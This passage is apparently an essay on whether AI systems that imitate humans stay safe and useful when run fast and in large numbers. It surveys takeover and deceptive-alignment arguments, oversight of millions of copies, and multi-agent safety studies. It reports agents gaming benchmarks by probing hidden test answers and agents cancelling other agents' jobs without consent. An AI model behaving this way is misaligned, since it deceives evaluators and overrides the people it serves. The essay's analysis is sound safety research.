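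Soares could reply that solving a stated problem is different from inventing the concepts needed to state it. That reply looked strong in August. *No, AI Doesn't Mean the End of Mathematics—at Least Not Yet* (2026) sorted the results up to then into counterexamples and new applications of known techniques. The Algorithmic Bridge's *The Month AI Conquered Math* lists two counterexamples from July, to conjectures 30 and 153 years old. A counterexample can be a lucky find that needs no new theory. But counterexamples made up only 21% of the October results. In djbinder's count, they are a similar share of AI results on the 300 most-discussed problems, slightly below their share of human results from the past decade.

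Mathematicians disagree about how original the rest are. In Proofs and Prompts' *100+ reactions to 100+ solutions* (2026), Roman Sauer describes finding a favourite trick of his own, which replaces one kind of geometric object with another from a different field, in the solutions to two unrelated problems, and he calls both solutions "deeply creative". In *The Mathocalypse* (2026), Aaronson credits the October papers with clever new ideas that mathematicians could put to many other uses. The celebrated paper on the zeta function proves a new sieve, but it describes its contribution as making two existing methods compatible. Carrying a known tool into a distant field takes real insight, and people have built careers on it, but Soares has in mind the rebuilding of a whole subject.

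The Riemann hypothesis, which Levent Alpöge of Anthropic proved with Claude in November, is harder to classify. Alpöge chose the general direction, which combined two ideas from a simpler setting, one of them new. He says Claude then got well ahead of him, for instance by suggesting a far longer construction than he would have expected to need. The argument derives from one that Sergei Stepanov used on a related problem decades earlier. Only a week before the proof, forecasters expected one in about 2035, according to a comment by Yudkowsky quoted in Zvi (2026), *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis*. Yudkowsky expects the same methods to make AI very good at anything people can definitely test.

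New concepts are hard to test in that way, since a framework may take years to prove its worth. Ruthenis, in *Thane Ruthenis's Shortform*, argues that AI can improve without limit only on tasks with easily checked results, and that progress elsewhere stays tied to the pace of humans. If he is right, the mathematical record would be least informative about alignment theory. In a passage that Willison (2026) reproduces, Tao expresses a related worry that AI can now solve a problem before the research project around it has reached its full potential. Mathematicians value many hard problems for the theories that people built while failing to solve them, and if a problem is solved quickly, such theories may never be built.

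The systems behind these results aren't pure imitators either, so the count of 32 doesn't measure what faithful copies of mathematicians could do. The results do show that many old problems could be solved in far fewer steps than their age suggested. Where a mathematician might plausibly have taken those steps, as in the solutions that used Sauer's trick, a fast imitator with a wide enough education might have found the solution too.

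The Riemann proof may not be of that kind. *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis* (Rubinstein, 2026) describes a formal proof of about 17 million lines. Rubinstein's computers had checked all of it by the day after the announcement. He wrote a 265-page guide for human readers with the help of three AI models, but it still rested on thirteen hypotheses that it stated without fully proving.

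## Does an imitator stay faithful and safe when run fast and in bulk?

A mistaken proof does little harm if a computer checks it before anyone relies on it. Most of the jobs Cohen had in mind for imitators, such as monitoring people, hacking and managing other imitators, have no such checker. Safety in those jobs depends on whether the imitators keep behaving like the people they copy, however long they run and however many there are.

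### Arguments about a single imitator

Cohen and Hutter argue that a system that caused human extinction would be a terrible imitation of a human. They then respond to six arguments that an imitator could cause extinction anyway. In most of these arguments, some part of the imitator pursues its own aims.

In 2008 Yudkowsky suggested that a very good predictor has to choose what to think about, and that the part making those choices has the goal of predicting accurately. Taking over the world's computers would serve that goal. Cohen and Hutter reply that such a part learns the effects of its choices from experience, and that those choices have only ever changed the course of one computation. A theory in which they also affect the outside world is more complicated and explains the past no better, so the part has no reason to adopt it.

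Yudkowsky argued in 2023 that a system able to imitate a person making plans must contain a planner, which would find that gaining power helps with almost any goal. The reply is that imitation needs a planner only as good as people are, and people plan a bit lazily. Besides, a plan the system works out to predict someone is only numbers in memory until something carries it out.

Evan Hubinger and colleagues described deceptive alignment in 2019. In the version Cohen and Hutter consider, a planner inside the network imitates well during training so that training leaves it unchanged, then pursues its own goal after release. One reply is that another part of the network works out what a human would do, and the planner's only useful contribution during training is to approve that part's output. A part that always approved would do just as well, so further training should gradually remove the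 planner. Cohen and Hutter don't consider this reply decisive, because it depends on how engineers build the network.

Christiano's argument is stranger. An imitator might give weight to the theory that intelligent beings elsewhere are broadcasting its data and will insert mistakes at well-chosen moments. The reply is that this theory has to specify the beings as well as everything a direct explanation specifies. Christiano thinks only that his argument might be correct.

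The writer Gwern Branwen imagined an imitator of human text that concludes it is a character in a story about a superintelligence and continues the story. One reply is that human authors don't know how to take over the world, so a story that imitates theirs won't contain a working plan. This is convincing for one imitated author, but less so for a million fast copies continuing the same story, because they could research the plan, test parts of it and correct the mistakes.

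Scale also weakens the original argument. A critic of the paper objected that nobody has gained total control over humanity because nobody has been able to, and that many people have wanted more power than they could get. They would be surprised if fewer than one person in ten would take ten trillion dollars without other people's consent, given the chance. The critic still expected imitators to be safe, but only because they would be weak, and running them fast and in bulk is meant to make them powerful.

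A defender answered that hardly anyone would choose extinction even with total control, since it would kill their own family and friends. That seems right, and Cohen and Hutter's conclusion covers only extinction, so it doesn't rule out a tyranny run by faithful imitations of ambitious people.

### Planning before restraint

David Krueger (2019) argues in *Imitation learning considered unsafe?* that a flexible system trained on human decisions should learn to plan, because people make many of those decisions by planning. It won't learn to plan exactly as people do, though, and its version may lack the limits that keep human planning harmless. For example, a person might look only a certain distance ahead, while the imitator learns to plan with no such limit.

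Cohen replied that the data would rule this out. He pictured an imitator that compares many explanations of a person's behaviour. Suppose one explanation is that the person is a brilliant planner who would take over the world to reach some goal. That explanation predicts that the person will try to take over the world. The person never does, so the imitator drops the explanation, whatever the goal. An explanation with human-like planning and a slightly wrong goal might survive, but Cohen didn't expect it to cause a catastrophe.

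Krueger called this a very good argument but was unsure how decisive it was, because neural networks may not compare explanations in such an orderly way and seem to learn partly in jumps. A network might suddenly discover planning and only later add the human shortcuts and restrictions, leaving a dangerous interval. As a rough guess, he put the chance that simple approaches would produce an unwanted planner of this kind at about 40%. He also acknowledged that the mistakes might be harmless, or that designers could restrict the network so that it can't learn to plan this way.

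Cohen and Hutter later added that a system clever enough to take over the world should be able to tell human planning from perfect planning. A model that treated people as ordinary planners in most situations and perfect planners in a few would also be oddly complicated.

The dangerous interval matters less if the system takes no actions until training is over, as in Cohen's plan to freeze the policy before using it. Krueger's example of an unlimited horizon is harder to dismiss. If the record contains only tasks that take an afternoon, someone who cares about the next ten years and someone who cares about the next ten thousand might do them all in the same way. Cohen's reply rules out planners with too much ability, since they would have done something no human does. It doesn't rule out a planner with ordinary ability and a very long horizon, which, like a human, couldn't have taken over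 the world in an afternoon. Its longer horizon would affect its behavior noticeably only in a very long run, or when it had many copies to work with.

### What a small error permits

Even without a hidden planner, no learned imitation is exact. The usual measure of the error on one decision is the divergence

D = Σ p(a) log[p(a)/π(a)],

where p(a) is the probability that the person takes action a, π(a) is the imitator's probability, and the sum runs over all the available actions. Behavioural cloning reduces this number, because the average it minimises equals D plus a constant that depends only on the person.

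If a doctor orders a blood test 70% of the time, an imitator that orders it 69.35% of the time has a divergence of about 0.0001, and nobody would notice the difference. A second imitator has about the same divergence if it copies the doctor perfectly except in one decision in 10,000, when it does something no doctor would ever do.

So we can't tell from a small divergence whether the remaining errors are dangerous. Christiano argues similarly in *Against mimicry* that when a system can't match a person exactly, the outcome depends on how it approximates that goal. The system could, for example, maximise a rater's score for how well it reproduces the intended behaviour. Christiano calls maximisation a sensible fallback, but it brings back some of the problems that imitation was supposed to avoid.

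Errors also add up. If each decision departs from the person's by a divergence of at most e, given everything that came before, then n decisions depart by at most n × e. A standard result called Pinsker's inequality turns this into a limit on behaviour. The probability of any event, such as a patient's death, can differ between the person and the imitator by at most

√(ne/2).

The probability that the imitator at least once does something the person would never do is at most 1 − exp(−ne), which is a tighter limit. The table uses e = 0.0001.

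| Decisions | Limit on the difference for any event | Limit on the chance of something the person would never do |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.7% | 0.01% |
| 100 | 7% | 1% |
| 1,000 | 22% | 10% |
| 20,000 | 100%, so no limit | 86% |
| 1,000,000 | No limit | Over 99.99% |

A person making one decision a minute takes about two working months to make 20,000 decisions. An imitator at 100 times human speed makes them in under three and a half hours, and 100 such copies make them in two minutes.

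These are limits rather than forecasts. Most errors will probably be like the slightly lower rate of blood tests. An imitator that never does anything inhuman could make a million decisions safely, but a low average error can't guarantee this.

Testing can give more direct evidence, and having many copies makes it faster. To be 95% confident that a disaster happens less than once in a billion decisions, operators need about three billion test decisions without one. A million copies, each making 100 decisions a minute, would finish in half an hour. But in real use the same copies would make a billion decisions every ten minutes, so even a disaster rate near that limit could mean about one every ten minutes. The test is also informative only if its situations resemble the real ones.

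Cohen's household scheme keeps e small by consulting the real people whenever the imitator expects to learn more than a set threshold. When the imitator acts alone, its divergence e is at most that threshold divided by the probability it assigns to the correct model of the household. With a threshold of one in a million and a probability of 1%, e is at most 0.0001. But the operators don't know that probability, and the guarantee fails if the system doesn't consider the correct model at all.

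### Ten ordinary decisions

A quantilizer, which picks at random from the top fraction q of human actions, is deliberately less faithful than an imitator. With q = 0.1, no action is more than ten times as likely as it is for the human. If harms add up, the expected total harm is also at most ten times the human's, however many decisions are made. Suppose a clerk has a one-in-a-million chance of leaking a customer's file with each decision. Over 10,000 decisions, we would expect 0.01 leaks from the clerk and at most 0.1 from the quantilizer.

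The factor grows much faster if a harm requires several decisions to coincide. Suppose ten traders at a bank each dump a large block of bonds on one morning in ten, independently of each other, and the market crashes if all ten do it on the same morning. The chance of that on any given morning is one in ten billion, or about once in 40 million years of trading. Now suppose ten quantilizers replace the traders, each choosing from the most profitable tenth of what a trader might do, and dumping the bonds makes up that whole tenth. Every quantilizer then dumps bonds every morning, so the crash becomes 10^10 times as likely and happens on the first day, even though each sale is one that a human trader makes about twice a month.

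This is the worst case, in which the score favours all ten steps. A mixture of helpful and harmful steps would raise the risk by less. But the risk is the same whether one quantilizer takes ten steps in a row or ten copies take one each, so adding copies creates more chances for the worst case to occur.

Operators can restore the factor of ten by drawing complete ten-step plans from the human distribution and choosing among the best tenth of those. *Quantilal Control for Finite MDPs* extends quantilization to sequences in which each decision changes the situation for the next. It gives a polynomial-time algorithm for finding the policy, so the computation is not qualitatively harder than ordinary optimisation. However, choosing among whole plans makes the system less useful. If operators quantilize over a whole year's work, they get one of the best years in ten that an ordinary person might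 have, instead of an exceptional choice every minute.

Choosing among actions by score also makes errors in the imitation more dangerous. If a learned model gives a one-in-10,000 chance to an action no human would take, and that action scores highly, a quantilizer with q = 0.1 can raise the chance to one in 1,000. Cohen and colleagues found a related problem with the penalty that keeps language models near their base policy. It is unreliable for advanced agents because the base policy is only a learned prediction of a trusted one.

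With perfect imitation and no selection, each decision is exactly as likely to be harmful as the human's. But ten perfect copies of one trader can be more dangerous than ten different traders. If the copies all read the same news and react in the same way, they may sell their bonds on the same mornings, which could cause repeated crashes.

Today's agents react alike. *Groups of AI agents underuse resources despite shared evidence of increased capacity* (2026) describes groups of nine agents that could send requests to either of two resources, A and B. To complete all eight jobs, a group had to send at least six requests to A and two to B. When all nine agents running on the model Sol saw the same number in their instructions, 17 of 24 groups sent every request to A and completed only six jobs. The other seven groups sent almost nothing to A and did worse. When each agent saw a different number,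 the overall share of requests going to A hardly changed, but nine of the 24 groups completed all eight jobs. Giving copies different information can therefore make them react less alike, but only if they respond to the differences.

### A million copies of Joe

The safety researcher Steven Byrnes made the case for scale in a challenge to Wyeth. He asked why developers who found a learning algorithm that behaves just like an adult called Joe shouldn't stop there, run a million copies of Joe at 100 times human speed, and have them work together on preventing an AI catastrophe. That seemed to him much simpler than Wyeth's step-by-step procedure.

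Wyeth replied that it may be hard to imitate Joe faithfully for a thousand years. It isn't clear what the right behaviour would be, because no human has lived that long. Running Joe for shorter periods on many problems at once avoids this difficulty, but Wyeth expected an AI used this way to be much less capable than easier kinds of AI.

The problem starts long before the thousandth year. Running nonstop at 100 times human speed, an imitator gets through the working hours of a 40-year career in 33 days. After that it has more working experience than almost any real person, and no record of Joe can show what he would do next. He might become wiser, or bored, or obsessed with one theory. If the imitation became obsessed, developers couldn't tell whether it had gone wrong or was imitating Joe correctly.

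Byrnes also pointed out that people go on learning while they work, so something has to keep changing the imitator's weights as it runs. If a reward guides those changes, the system gradually stops being an imitator. Wyeth answered that training should teach the system to imitate Joe's learning as well as his actions. The running system would then change itself the way Joe's experiences would have changed him. This would require examples of how Joe's thinking develops over long periods, which are much harder to collect than examples of what he does in an afternoon.

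Working among a million copies of oneself is just as unfamiliar. In the discussion of Cohen's household proposal, a commenter asked whether an imitator might panic on realising that its childhood memories were invented, or whether one that managed others might become ambitious. Cohen suggested asking what the real household members would do if someone called them in to choose the next action. He doubted that everyone would end up dead if the members were well-adjusted, however strange things became for them. But the household members are human and did have childhoods, so they can't demonstrate how they would react to learning that they weren't human and that their childhood memories were invented.

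Cohen was fairly sure that seven billion imitators, one for each person then alive, would be enough to police the world. The commenter replied that a workforce able to do this could also take over, which could be catastrophic if its values were inhuman. Cohen thought real people could stay in charge, because they would control everything the imitators observe, could watch them all the time, and could reward or punish them using almost no resources. He saw this as closer to keeping order in a large human society than to the usual problem of controlling an alien intelligence. The commenter doubted that past societies had kept order very robustly, and worried about what so much power would do to the values of the people in charge.

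Human rulers have also never governed subjects who think a hundred times as fast as they do. If the imitators did a year's worth of planning for a rebellion, the rulers would have less than four days to notice.

### Teams that check less than one agent would

Researchers have tested whether agents that behave well alone still do so in groups, though no experiment has run an imitator for a thousand years. In *Aligning AI Teams*, Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues (2026) asked agents to write a program that decides which hospital patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The program was supposed to catch at least 95% of cases at an average cost of no more than $1,000 per patient. No program could do both, so the agents had to decide which goal to sacrifice. Among 100 patients, 28 of them sick, treating 27 of the sick and none of the healthy would still cost an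 average of $1,445 per patient.

In some runs, one agent did the whole job. In others, a project manager agent split it among eight programmer agents, all running on the same model. With Anthropic's Mythos Preview, the most capable model in the test, the share of sepsis cases caught was 59 percentage points lower for the team's program than for the single agent's. The gap was about 35 points for Claude Opus 4.6 and 4.7, but only 1 to 5 points for two less capable models.

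Greater ability doesn't always widen the gap. In a second task, agents built a news recommender and had to weigh misinformation against page views. Mythos Preview had the smallest gap, at 3 points, while the other models' gaps were between 12 and 17. A developer who tested models on only one of these tasks would have drawn the wrong conclusion about the other.

Srinivasan and colleagues attribute much of the gap to diffusion of responsibility, the tendency of people in a group to leave a problem to others. Team members kept to their own parts of the program. They were less likely than single agents to test the whole program on real data, to discover that it was missing sick patients, and to fix the fault if they found it. Across the five models, a single agent caught 24 points more cases than a team. The difference fell to 4 points when the analysis controlled for whether any agent had tested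 the program, found the harm and tried to fix it. The evidence was weaker for the recommender, where these behaviours consistently explained part of the gap for only one model.

On the sepsis task, having agents review each other's work didn't reliably help, even when the reviewers were told to look for safety problems. Telling every programmer that they were personally responsible for the safety of the whole system didn't reliably help either. A group chat helped somewhat with the two most capable models. The most reliable remedy was to put one agent in charge of safety, with permission to change anybody's code, and to have the manager write down the safety requirements before dividing the work. On the sepsis task, this brought every model's team back to about the level of a single agent. On the recommender, it worked for every model except Opus 4.6, where it closed only part of the gap.

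This suggests that good individuals don't necessarily make a safe workforce, though appointing a safety lead is a practical fix. The finding applies to imitators more directly than many findings about today's agents do, because people behave the same way. Psychologists have studied since the 1960s how bystanders fail to help when others are present, so a faithful imitation of a decent engineer would probably include the habit of assuming that somebody else has checked. The tests used only Anthropic's models and teams of fewer than twenty agents, and nobody knows whether one safety lead would be enough for a thousand.

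### When each agent serves somebody else

The agents on those teams all worked towards the same goals. In *Worse Together*, Paliskara, Namchittai and Lampinen (2026) gave each agent a different user to serve and made the agents share something scarce, such as a computing budget or a clinic's calendar. They compared each team with a single coordinator that served all the users at once.

In the budget task, the coordinator running on Claude Opus 5 achieved 64% of the best possible result. A team whose members could message each other achieved 30%, and a team that couldn't communicate achieved 7%. Many agents did nothing. As teams of Claude Sonnet 5 agents grew from four to sixteen, the share of agents that ever acted fell from 66% to 10%. The larger teams faced different scenarios, so size may not explain the whole fall.

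Other agents, running on OpenAI's and Alibaba's models, cancelled or cut back their colleagues' jobs without consent between four and seven times per run, while Opus 5 agents never did. Runs with this interference usually scored higher than runs of the same scenario without it. An operator who kept the highest-scoring teams would therefore tend to keep those whose agents override each other.

Another task involved group food orders and bookings in which one user had a particular request. In nine of the 25 scenarios, the request concerned safety, such as eating early because of a medicine. Coordinators honoured the request about twice as often as teams did. Another AI model read the transcripts and judged that in more than half of the Claude teams' runs, an agent also made a claim about somebody without evidence. A few such claims would matter much more in a tree of copies that passes persuasive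 messages upwards.

The remedy depended on the task. In the budget task, adding a leader improved the Claude teams at every size, and a leader told to rank jobs by value did better than the coordinator in groups of four and eight. In the ordering task, letting only a leader complete the order made almost no difference. The agents often placed the order before they had read a message containing the request. When Paliskara and colleagues blocked the order until the agent had read its messages, the agent honoured the request in 73% of the Opus 5 runs that had previously failed, compared with 46% when they repeated those runs without the block.

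Cohen's imitators would all work for the same operators, which should remove some of these conflicts. But a large hierarchy creates new ones, because each manager has a department's targets to meet and all the departments share the same chips. The designers could write rules against the failures they had seen in small teams, but other failures appear only in a larger organisation. At 100 times human speed, such a failure could affect a week's worth of human work in the first half hour a supervisor spent looking into it.

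## Could such a system be useful enough to matter?

Even if AIs that imitate skilled humans behaved perfectly, they would have to meet two conditions to be worth building. They must do enough work to make a real difference to the world. They must also arrive before AI systems that aren't restricted to human behaviour, at a cost that doesn't drive everyone to use those systems instead. They could meet the first condition and still fail the second. Sailing ships, for example, could still cross the Atlantic after they had lost most of their passengers to steamships.

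### A hundred founders

Steven Byrnes argued in 2026 that people underestimate what merely human-level AI could do. Jeff Bezos, the founder of Amazon, made about $250 billion. Byrnes suggested that a company could in principle earn $25 trillion over twenty years by having a hundred AIs with Bezos's ability start businesses. He also imagined a million AIs, each with the ability of the mathematician John von Neumann, that cooperate, think faster than people and share what they know. Byrnes would call this group a superintelligence, even though no single AI in it would be cleverer than von Neumann.

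Earning $25 trillion over twenty years is $1.25 trillion a year, about 1% of world output. But multiplying Bezos's fortune by a hundred to get that figure is too optimistic, because he opened an online bookshop just as the web was taking off, and many able founders of that time failed. If one in twenty comparable founders does as well, a hundred imitators would produce five such fortunes. Operators could run 2,000 imitators to try to produce a hundred, but these would compete for the same customers.

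Byrnes thinks results on this scale require AIs that act in the world without a human approving each step and that keep learning for years. He thinks this takes reinforcement learning, so he wasn't describing pure imitators either. His example is a good reason to think that human-level ability at large scale would be enough, but not to think that imitation can produce it.

### Milestones that count speed and numbers

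Forecasters also count speed and numbers when they define powerful AI. *AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, 2025) describes a scenario in which AI goes from automating all coding to superintelligence during 2027. The milestone at the start of that year is the superhuman coder. Under the definition in AI 2027's *Timelines Forecast*, a company must be able to run 30 times as many agents as it has research engineers, using 5% of its computing power. The agents must, on average, finish coding tasks 30 times as fast as the company's best engineer.

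A company with 1,000 research engineers would then have 30,000 agents doing as much coding as 900,000 people as good as its best engineer. No agent has to write a program that the best engineer couldn't, so a fast enough imitation of that engineer would meet the definition. The definition covers writing the code for experiments but not choosing which experiments to run.

The expected date has moved several times. In April 2025, three forecasts in *Forecasting time to automated superhuman coders* had medians of 2028, 2030 and 2033, with 2027 among the most likely single years. The forecasters later moved their forecast for autonomous coding to the early 2030s, according to the Irish Examiner's *AI expert delays timeline for its possible destruction of humanity*. *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (Lifland and Kokotajlo, February 2026) estimated that measurable progress had run at about 65%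 of the pace in the AI 2027 scenario.

Forecasts then began to move earlier again. AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) reports that Daniel Kokotajlo moved his median forecast for a slightly weaker milestone, the automated coder, from late 2029 to mid-2028. A company reaches this milestone when it would rather lay off all its human software engineers than stop using AI for software engineering.

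In August, *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026) calculated the milestone's date from how much AI was already helping programmers. Kokotajlo estimated that AI made them twice as fast and would make them twenty times as fast at the milestone. He expected the gain over normal speed to double every five months. The gain has to grow from 1 to 19, which takes a little over four doublings, or about 21 months, so the milestone would arrive in May 2028.

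The largest revision came in November, after METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, published its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR estimated that Anthropic was making progress about twice as fast as its historical rate, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times, and that perhaps 80% of the acceleration came from AI. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) calculated that AI alone was speeding up progress by a factor of 1.7. Even their most aggressive model in August had given this less than a 4% chance. They now expect that, some time in 2027, a company will prefer a staff of only AI researchers to a team of the world's best human researchers working without AI.

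Outsiders can't easily weigh this evidence. Anthropic redacted most of what METR had found most informative, and METR notes that much of it has several plausible interpretations.

### Nine agents and one alignment problem

Wyeth wants imitators to do safety research, so attempts to automate that research are the most relevant test of usefulness. Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026) describes an attempt to automate research on weak-to-strong supervision, in which a weak model teaches a stronger one. Researchers use this as a small-scale version of people supervising AI that is smarter than they are. A method scores 0 if the strong model ends up no better than its teacher, and 1 if it does as well as it would have if trained on correct answers. For example, if the teacher gets 60% of questions right and the strong model would get 80% after training on correct answers, a result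 of 75% scores 0.75.

Two human researchers spent seven days tuning four known methods and scored 0.23. Nine copies of Claude Opus 4.6 then worked for five days, sharing their findings on a forum, and scored 0.97. The agents worked 800 hours in total, at a cost of about $18,000, or $22 an hour. If the two people worked eight-hour days, they put in 112 hours, about a seventh of the agents' total. The result is good evidence that a lot of cheap labour can beat a little expensive labour, but weaker evidence that an agent is better than a person hour for hour.

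The methods only partly carried over to other tasks. The best one scored 0.94 on mathematics and 0.47 on coding, which was still twice the human result. The second best scored 0.75 on mathematics but made coding worse. When Wen, Qiu and colleagues (*Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*) tried one of the leading methods on Claude Sonnet 4 with Anthropic's own training system, the improvement was too small to distinguish from noise. They suspect they set up this trial poorly, but also note that the agents tend to exploit peculiarities of the models and data they are given.

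Each agent began with a different, deliberately vague suggestion. Without these suggestions, all nine soon settled on similar ideas and made much less progress, though they still scored almost three times the human result. Wen and colleagues think thousands of agents could in principle compress months of research into hours. But each training run took up to two hours, so in one afternoon they could try thousands of ideas and build on each other's results only a few times.

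These agents weren't pure imitators, and some didn't behave as an honest researcher would. One noticed that the most common answer to a mathematics problem was usually right and told the strong model to ignore its teacher. Others worked out hidden test answers by changing one prediction at a time and watching the score. The researchers had predicted none of these tricks, and they disqualified the entries they caught. But most of the successful methods were simple and intuitive, so a skilled person might have thought of them.

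A follow-up, *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*, covered ten alignment failures, including deception and sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear). Chen, Wen and Kirchner had five agents work on each failure for up to 48 hours. They also collected 30 ideas from 28 experienced safety researchers, covering seven of the failures. The agents beat the best human idea on all seven, after an average of 6.4 hours. An agent cost about $4 an hour and a researcher $150. But the researchers couldn't revise their ideas after seeing results, and the agents' score is the best of about 150 attempts, so Chen and colleagues don't treat this as a direct comparison.

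This time the methods also worked on models up to 4.7 times larger. In a separate run, Claude Sonnet 5 wrote training data for an early version of a stronger model, Claude Opus 4.8. After about 60 hours, the early version scored 65% for alignment, compared with 72% for the version Anthropic released after full alignment training.

### More results than people can read

In the follow-up, the agents proposed 1,601 methods. A person checking one each working day would need more than six years. Because every method had a score, people could ignore most of them and study the few at the top. Without a score, someone has to read a proposal to find out whether it's any good.

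The time needed to check research limits how many copies are useful. If checking a piece of research takes a tenth as long as a person would take to do it, a hundred reviewers can keep up with the output of a thousand researchers, and any further copies only add to the queue of unchecked work. If checking takes half as long as doing the work, as it might for a subtle theoretical argument, the same reviewers can keep up with only two hundred researchers.

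The philosopher Joe Carlsmith, in an essay on automating alignment research, sorts research by how hard it is to evaluate. Work that aims to raise a numerical score is the easiest to evaluate. Ordinary experimental science is harder, but people have a good record of judging it. Conceptual work, such as deciding what would count as evidence that an AI has no hidden goals, is the hardest because people can often check it only by thinking about it. Carlsmith hopes that a huge amount of automated experimental work will produce better ways to check conceptual work.

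Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues (2026) are less hopeful. In *Automated alignment is harder than you think*, they argue that automated research could persuade people that a dangerous AI is safe even if no agent is trying to deceive anyone. Training rewards agents for work that looks right to human judges, so the errors that remain tend to be ones they miss. Agents also make mistakes people don't expect, and may produce arguments people can't follow. Pure imitators would mostly avoid these problems, since nobody trains them to win approval and their mistakes should look human.

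Two of their other reasons apply fully to imitators. Copies make similar errors, and they produce so many results that people may not notice what the results have in common. Suppose ten safety tests each have a 30% chance of missing a dangerous flaw. If the tests fail independently, the chance that all ten miss it is about six in a million. But if all ten depend on one assumption that has a 5% chance of being wrong, and are useless if it's wrong, the chance is at least 5%. A thousand copies of one researcher could add hundreds of tests without reducing that 5%, because the copies would probably all make the same assumption.

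In *What Alignment Research Automation Should We Expect?*, Africa (2026) argues that the main bottleneck is at the start of research, when researchers turn vague worries into precise questions and decide which directions matter. Africa expected AI to do nearly all well-specified technical work within a year, but not to replace this judgment within 18 months. An AI that imitated the few researchers with good judgment would address this shortage. However, other AI may be developing such judgment too. In the August forecast, Brendan Halstead cites preliminary results in which Claude Opus 5 matched expert humans in research judgment on tasks with checkable answers.

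### Outsourcing to someone you can't judge

Wentworth doubts that people can hand alignment research to AI if they lack the expertise to judge the results. A plan that relies on their judgment fails if they can't tell a good step in an argument from a bad one and don't realise it. He also sees no way for them to check that the system is asking the right questions.

In reply, one reader proposed a way to detect unreliable judges. One AI argues in small steps that a design is safe, and another argues that it isn't, each looking for steps that the judges will accept. If both succeed, the judges' approval is worthless as evidence on that subject. If only one ever succeeds, their approval is probably better evidence. Operators could then look for kinds of questions on which nobody can convince the judges of both answers. The reader accepted that this would be extremely inefficient, but inefficiency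 matters less when AIs do most of the work.

The test can't reveal a mistake that all the judges share, because then only the wrong side would win. It also needs AIs that can find the most persuasive case for either answer, and an AI that imitates an ordinary researcher might not be able to do that.

Carlsmith considers a more direct reply. If human researchers could eventually solve alignment by themselves, they must be able to recognise good research by other humans, so they should also be able to recognise equally good research by an AI. He sees two weaknesses in this argument, which are that researchers disagree about which existing alignment work is good, and that they trust a colleague's work partly because they know the colleague was trying to get it right. They may lack that evidence about an AI. An AI that faithfully imitated a trusted colleague would provide some of it, which gives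 imitators an advantage over agents that have to be monitored for cheating.

### Is a person a harder target than a capable AI?

The second test concerns time and cost. In the discussion of Cohen's household proposal, Wei Dai argued that a safe imitation of a person would take more data, computing power and research to build than a human-level AI that doesn't have to resemble anyone. Of all the programs that could run a business, very few behave enough like a particular person to be as safe as that person. Training has to find one of those few, using expensive recordings of the people being imitated. An AI that only has to succeed at its task can learn about people later, once it is good at learning. Dai was less sure that imitators would cost more to run, but noted that designers who have to copy a person have less freedom to make the program efficient.

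Cohen thought imitating people was about as hard for an AI as pursuing a goal. A goal-seeking AI has to model the world, including the people in it, and an imitator has to model people, including their models of the world. The goal-seeking AI also has to spend time comparing plans, while the imitator only has to predict what the people it imitates would do.

Dai answered that a goal-seeking AI can ignore most of what makes one person different from another. A share-trading AI doesn't need to know which childhood memories make a particular trader nervous. An imitator has to learn such quirks, because nobody knows which ones it could safely leave out. He pointed out that game-playing AIs had reached human level through reinforcement learning before imitators could. Cohen agreed that chess requires no model of people and that driving requires only a rough one. But he argued that taking over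 the world would require a good understanding of how people plan and what makes them suspicious.

He estimated that if an imitator needs h steps of experience to predict people well enough to do useful work, a goal-seeking AI needs h + d steps to take over the world, with d much smaller than h. Useful imitators would then arrive slightly earlier. Suppose h steps take ten years and d steps take six months. A cautious laboratory that starts at the same time as a reckless one has six months to use its imitators before the reckless laboratory's AI can take over. If the cautious laboratory has 10% less computing power and progress slows in proportion, its imitators take just over eleven years, while the other laboratory's AI can take over after ten and a half. Dai's objection means that the reckless laboratory's AI might be dangerous in less than ten years, because it may not need to predict people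 that well.

Cohen and Dai have both been partly right so far. Predicting human text turned out to be a practical route to general ability, as Cohen's argument suggests. But developers built capable AI without first building an accurate imitation of one person, as Dai feared.

### The firm down the street

Byrnes describes the competitive problem in a related case, a company that wants people to inspect its AI's thinking. He estimates that a person consults their picture of the world about five times a second, which makes 144,000 thoughts in an eight-hour day. If an inspector spent one minute on each, checking them all would take 2,400 hours, more than a working year. Meanwhile, "the next firm down the street" would run 100,000 such AIs at full speed.

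A company using imitators wouldn't need to inspect their every thought, because it would rely on the imitation being faithful. But it would still have to give up every method that works better than a person's. An imitator that cost ten times as much as the $4 agents in the August study would, at $40 an hour, still be far cheaper than the $150 researcher. But a company that could hire the $4 agent would have no commercial reason to choose the imitator unless the imitator did better work or customers valued its safety.

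Unrestricted AI is also already speeding up its own development. Anthropic's safety policy counts acceleration as dramatic when automating AI research plausibly makes progress twice as fast as the best sustained rate before AI contributed much. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, concludes from METR's report that Anthropic has probably crossed that threshold. If the lower figure of 1.7 held for a year, a company with such AI would make more than 20 months of progress while a company without it made 12. A company that used imitators instead would need a similar boost from them to keep up.

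Imitators of good researchers might not help all research equally. Much research into making AI more capable has a clear score to improve, while much alignment research does not, so Chen and colleagues worry that automated alignment work will advance more slowly than AI's capabilities. Imitators would be most valuable for research without a clear score, but only if they were ready before other companies had built systems that needed that research.

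Carlsmith supports a similar plan to improve human labour, for example by running detailed copies of human brains, if people do it ethically and cautiously. He worries that the plan would require AI companies to hold back for too long. Wyeth's plan would benefit from an enforced worldwide pause, which would give imitators time to catch up. Without a pause, a laboratory could still use a few thousand imitators to review safety research by other AIs. That is a much smaller job than policing the world, and the laboratory might pay more for reviewers it trusts, but it would need them before it acted on the research.
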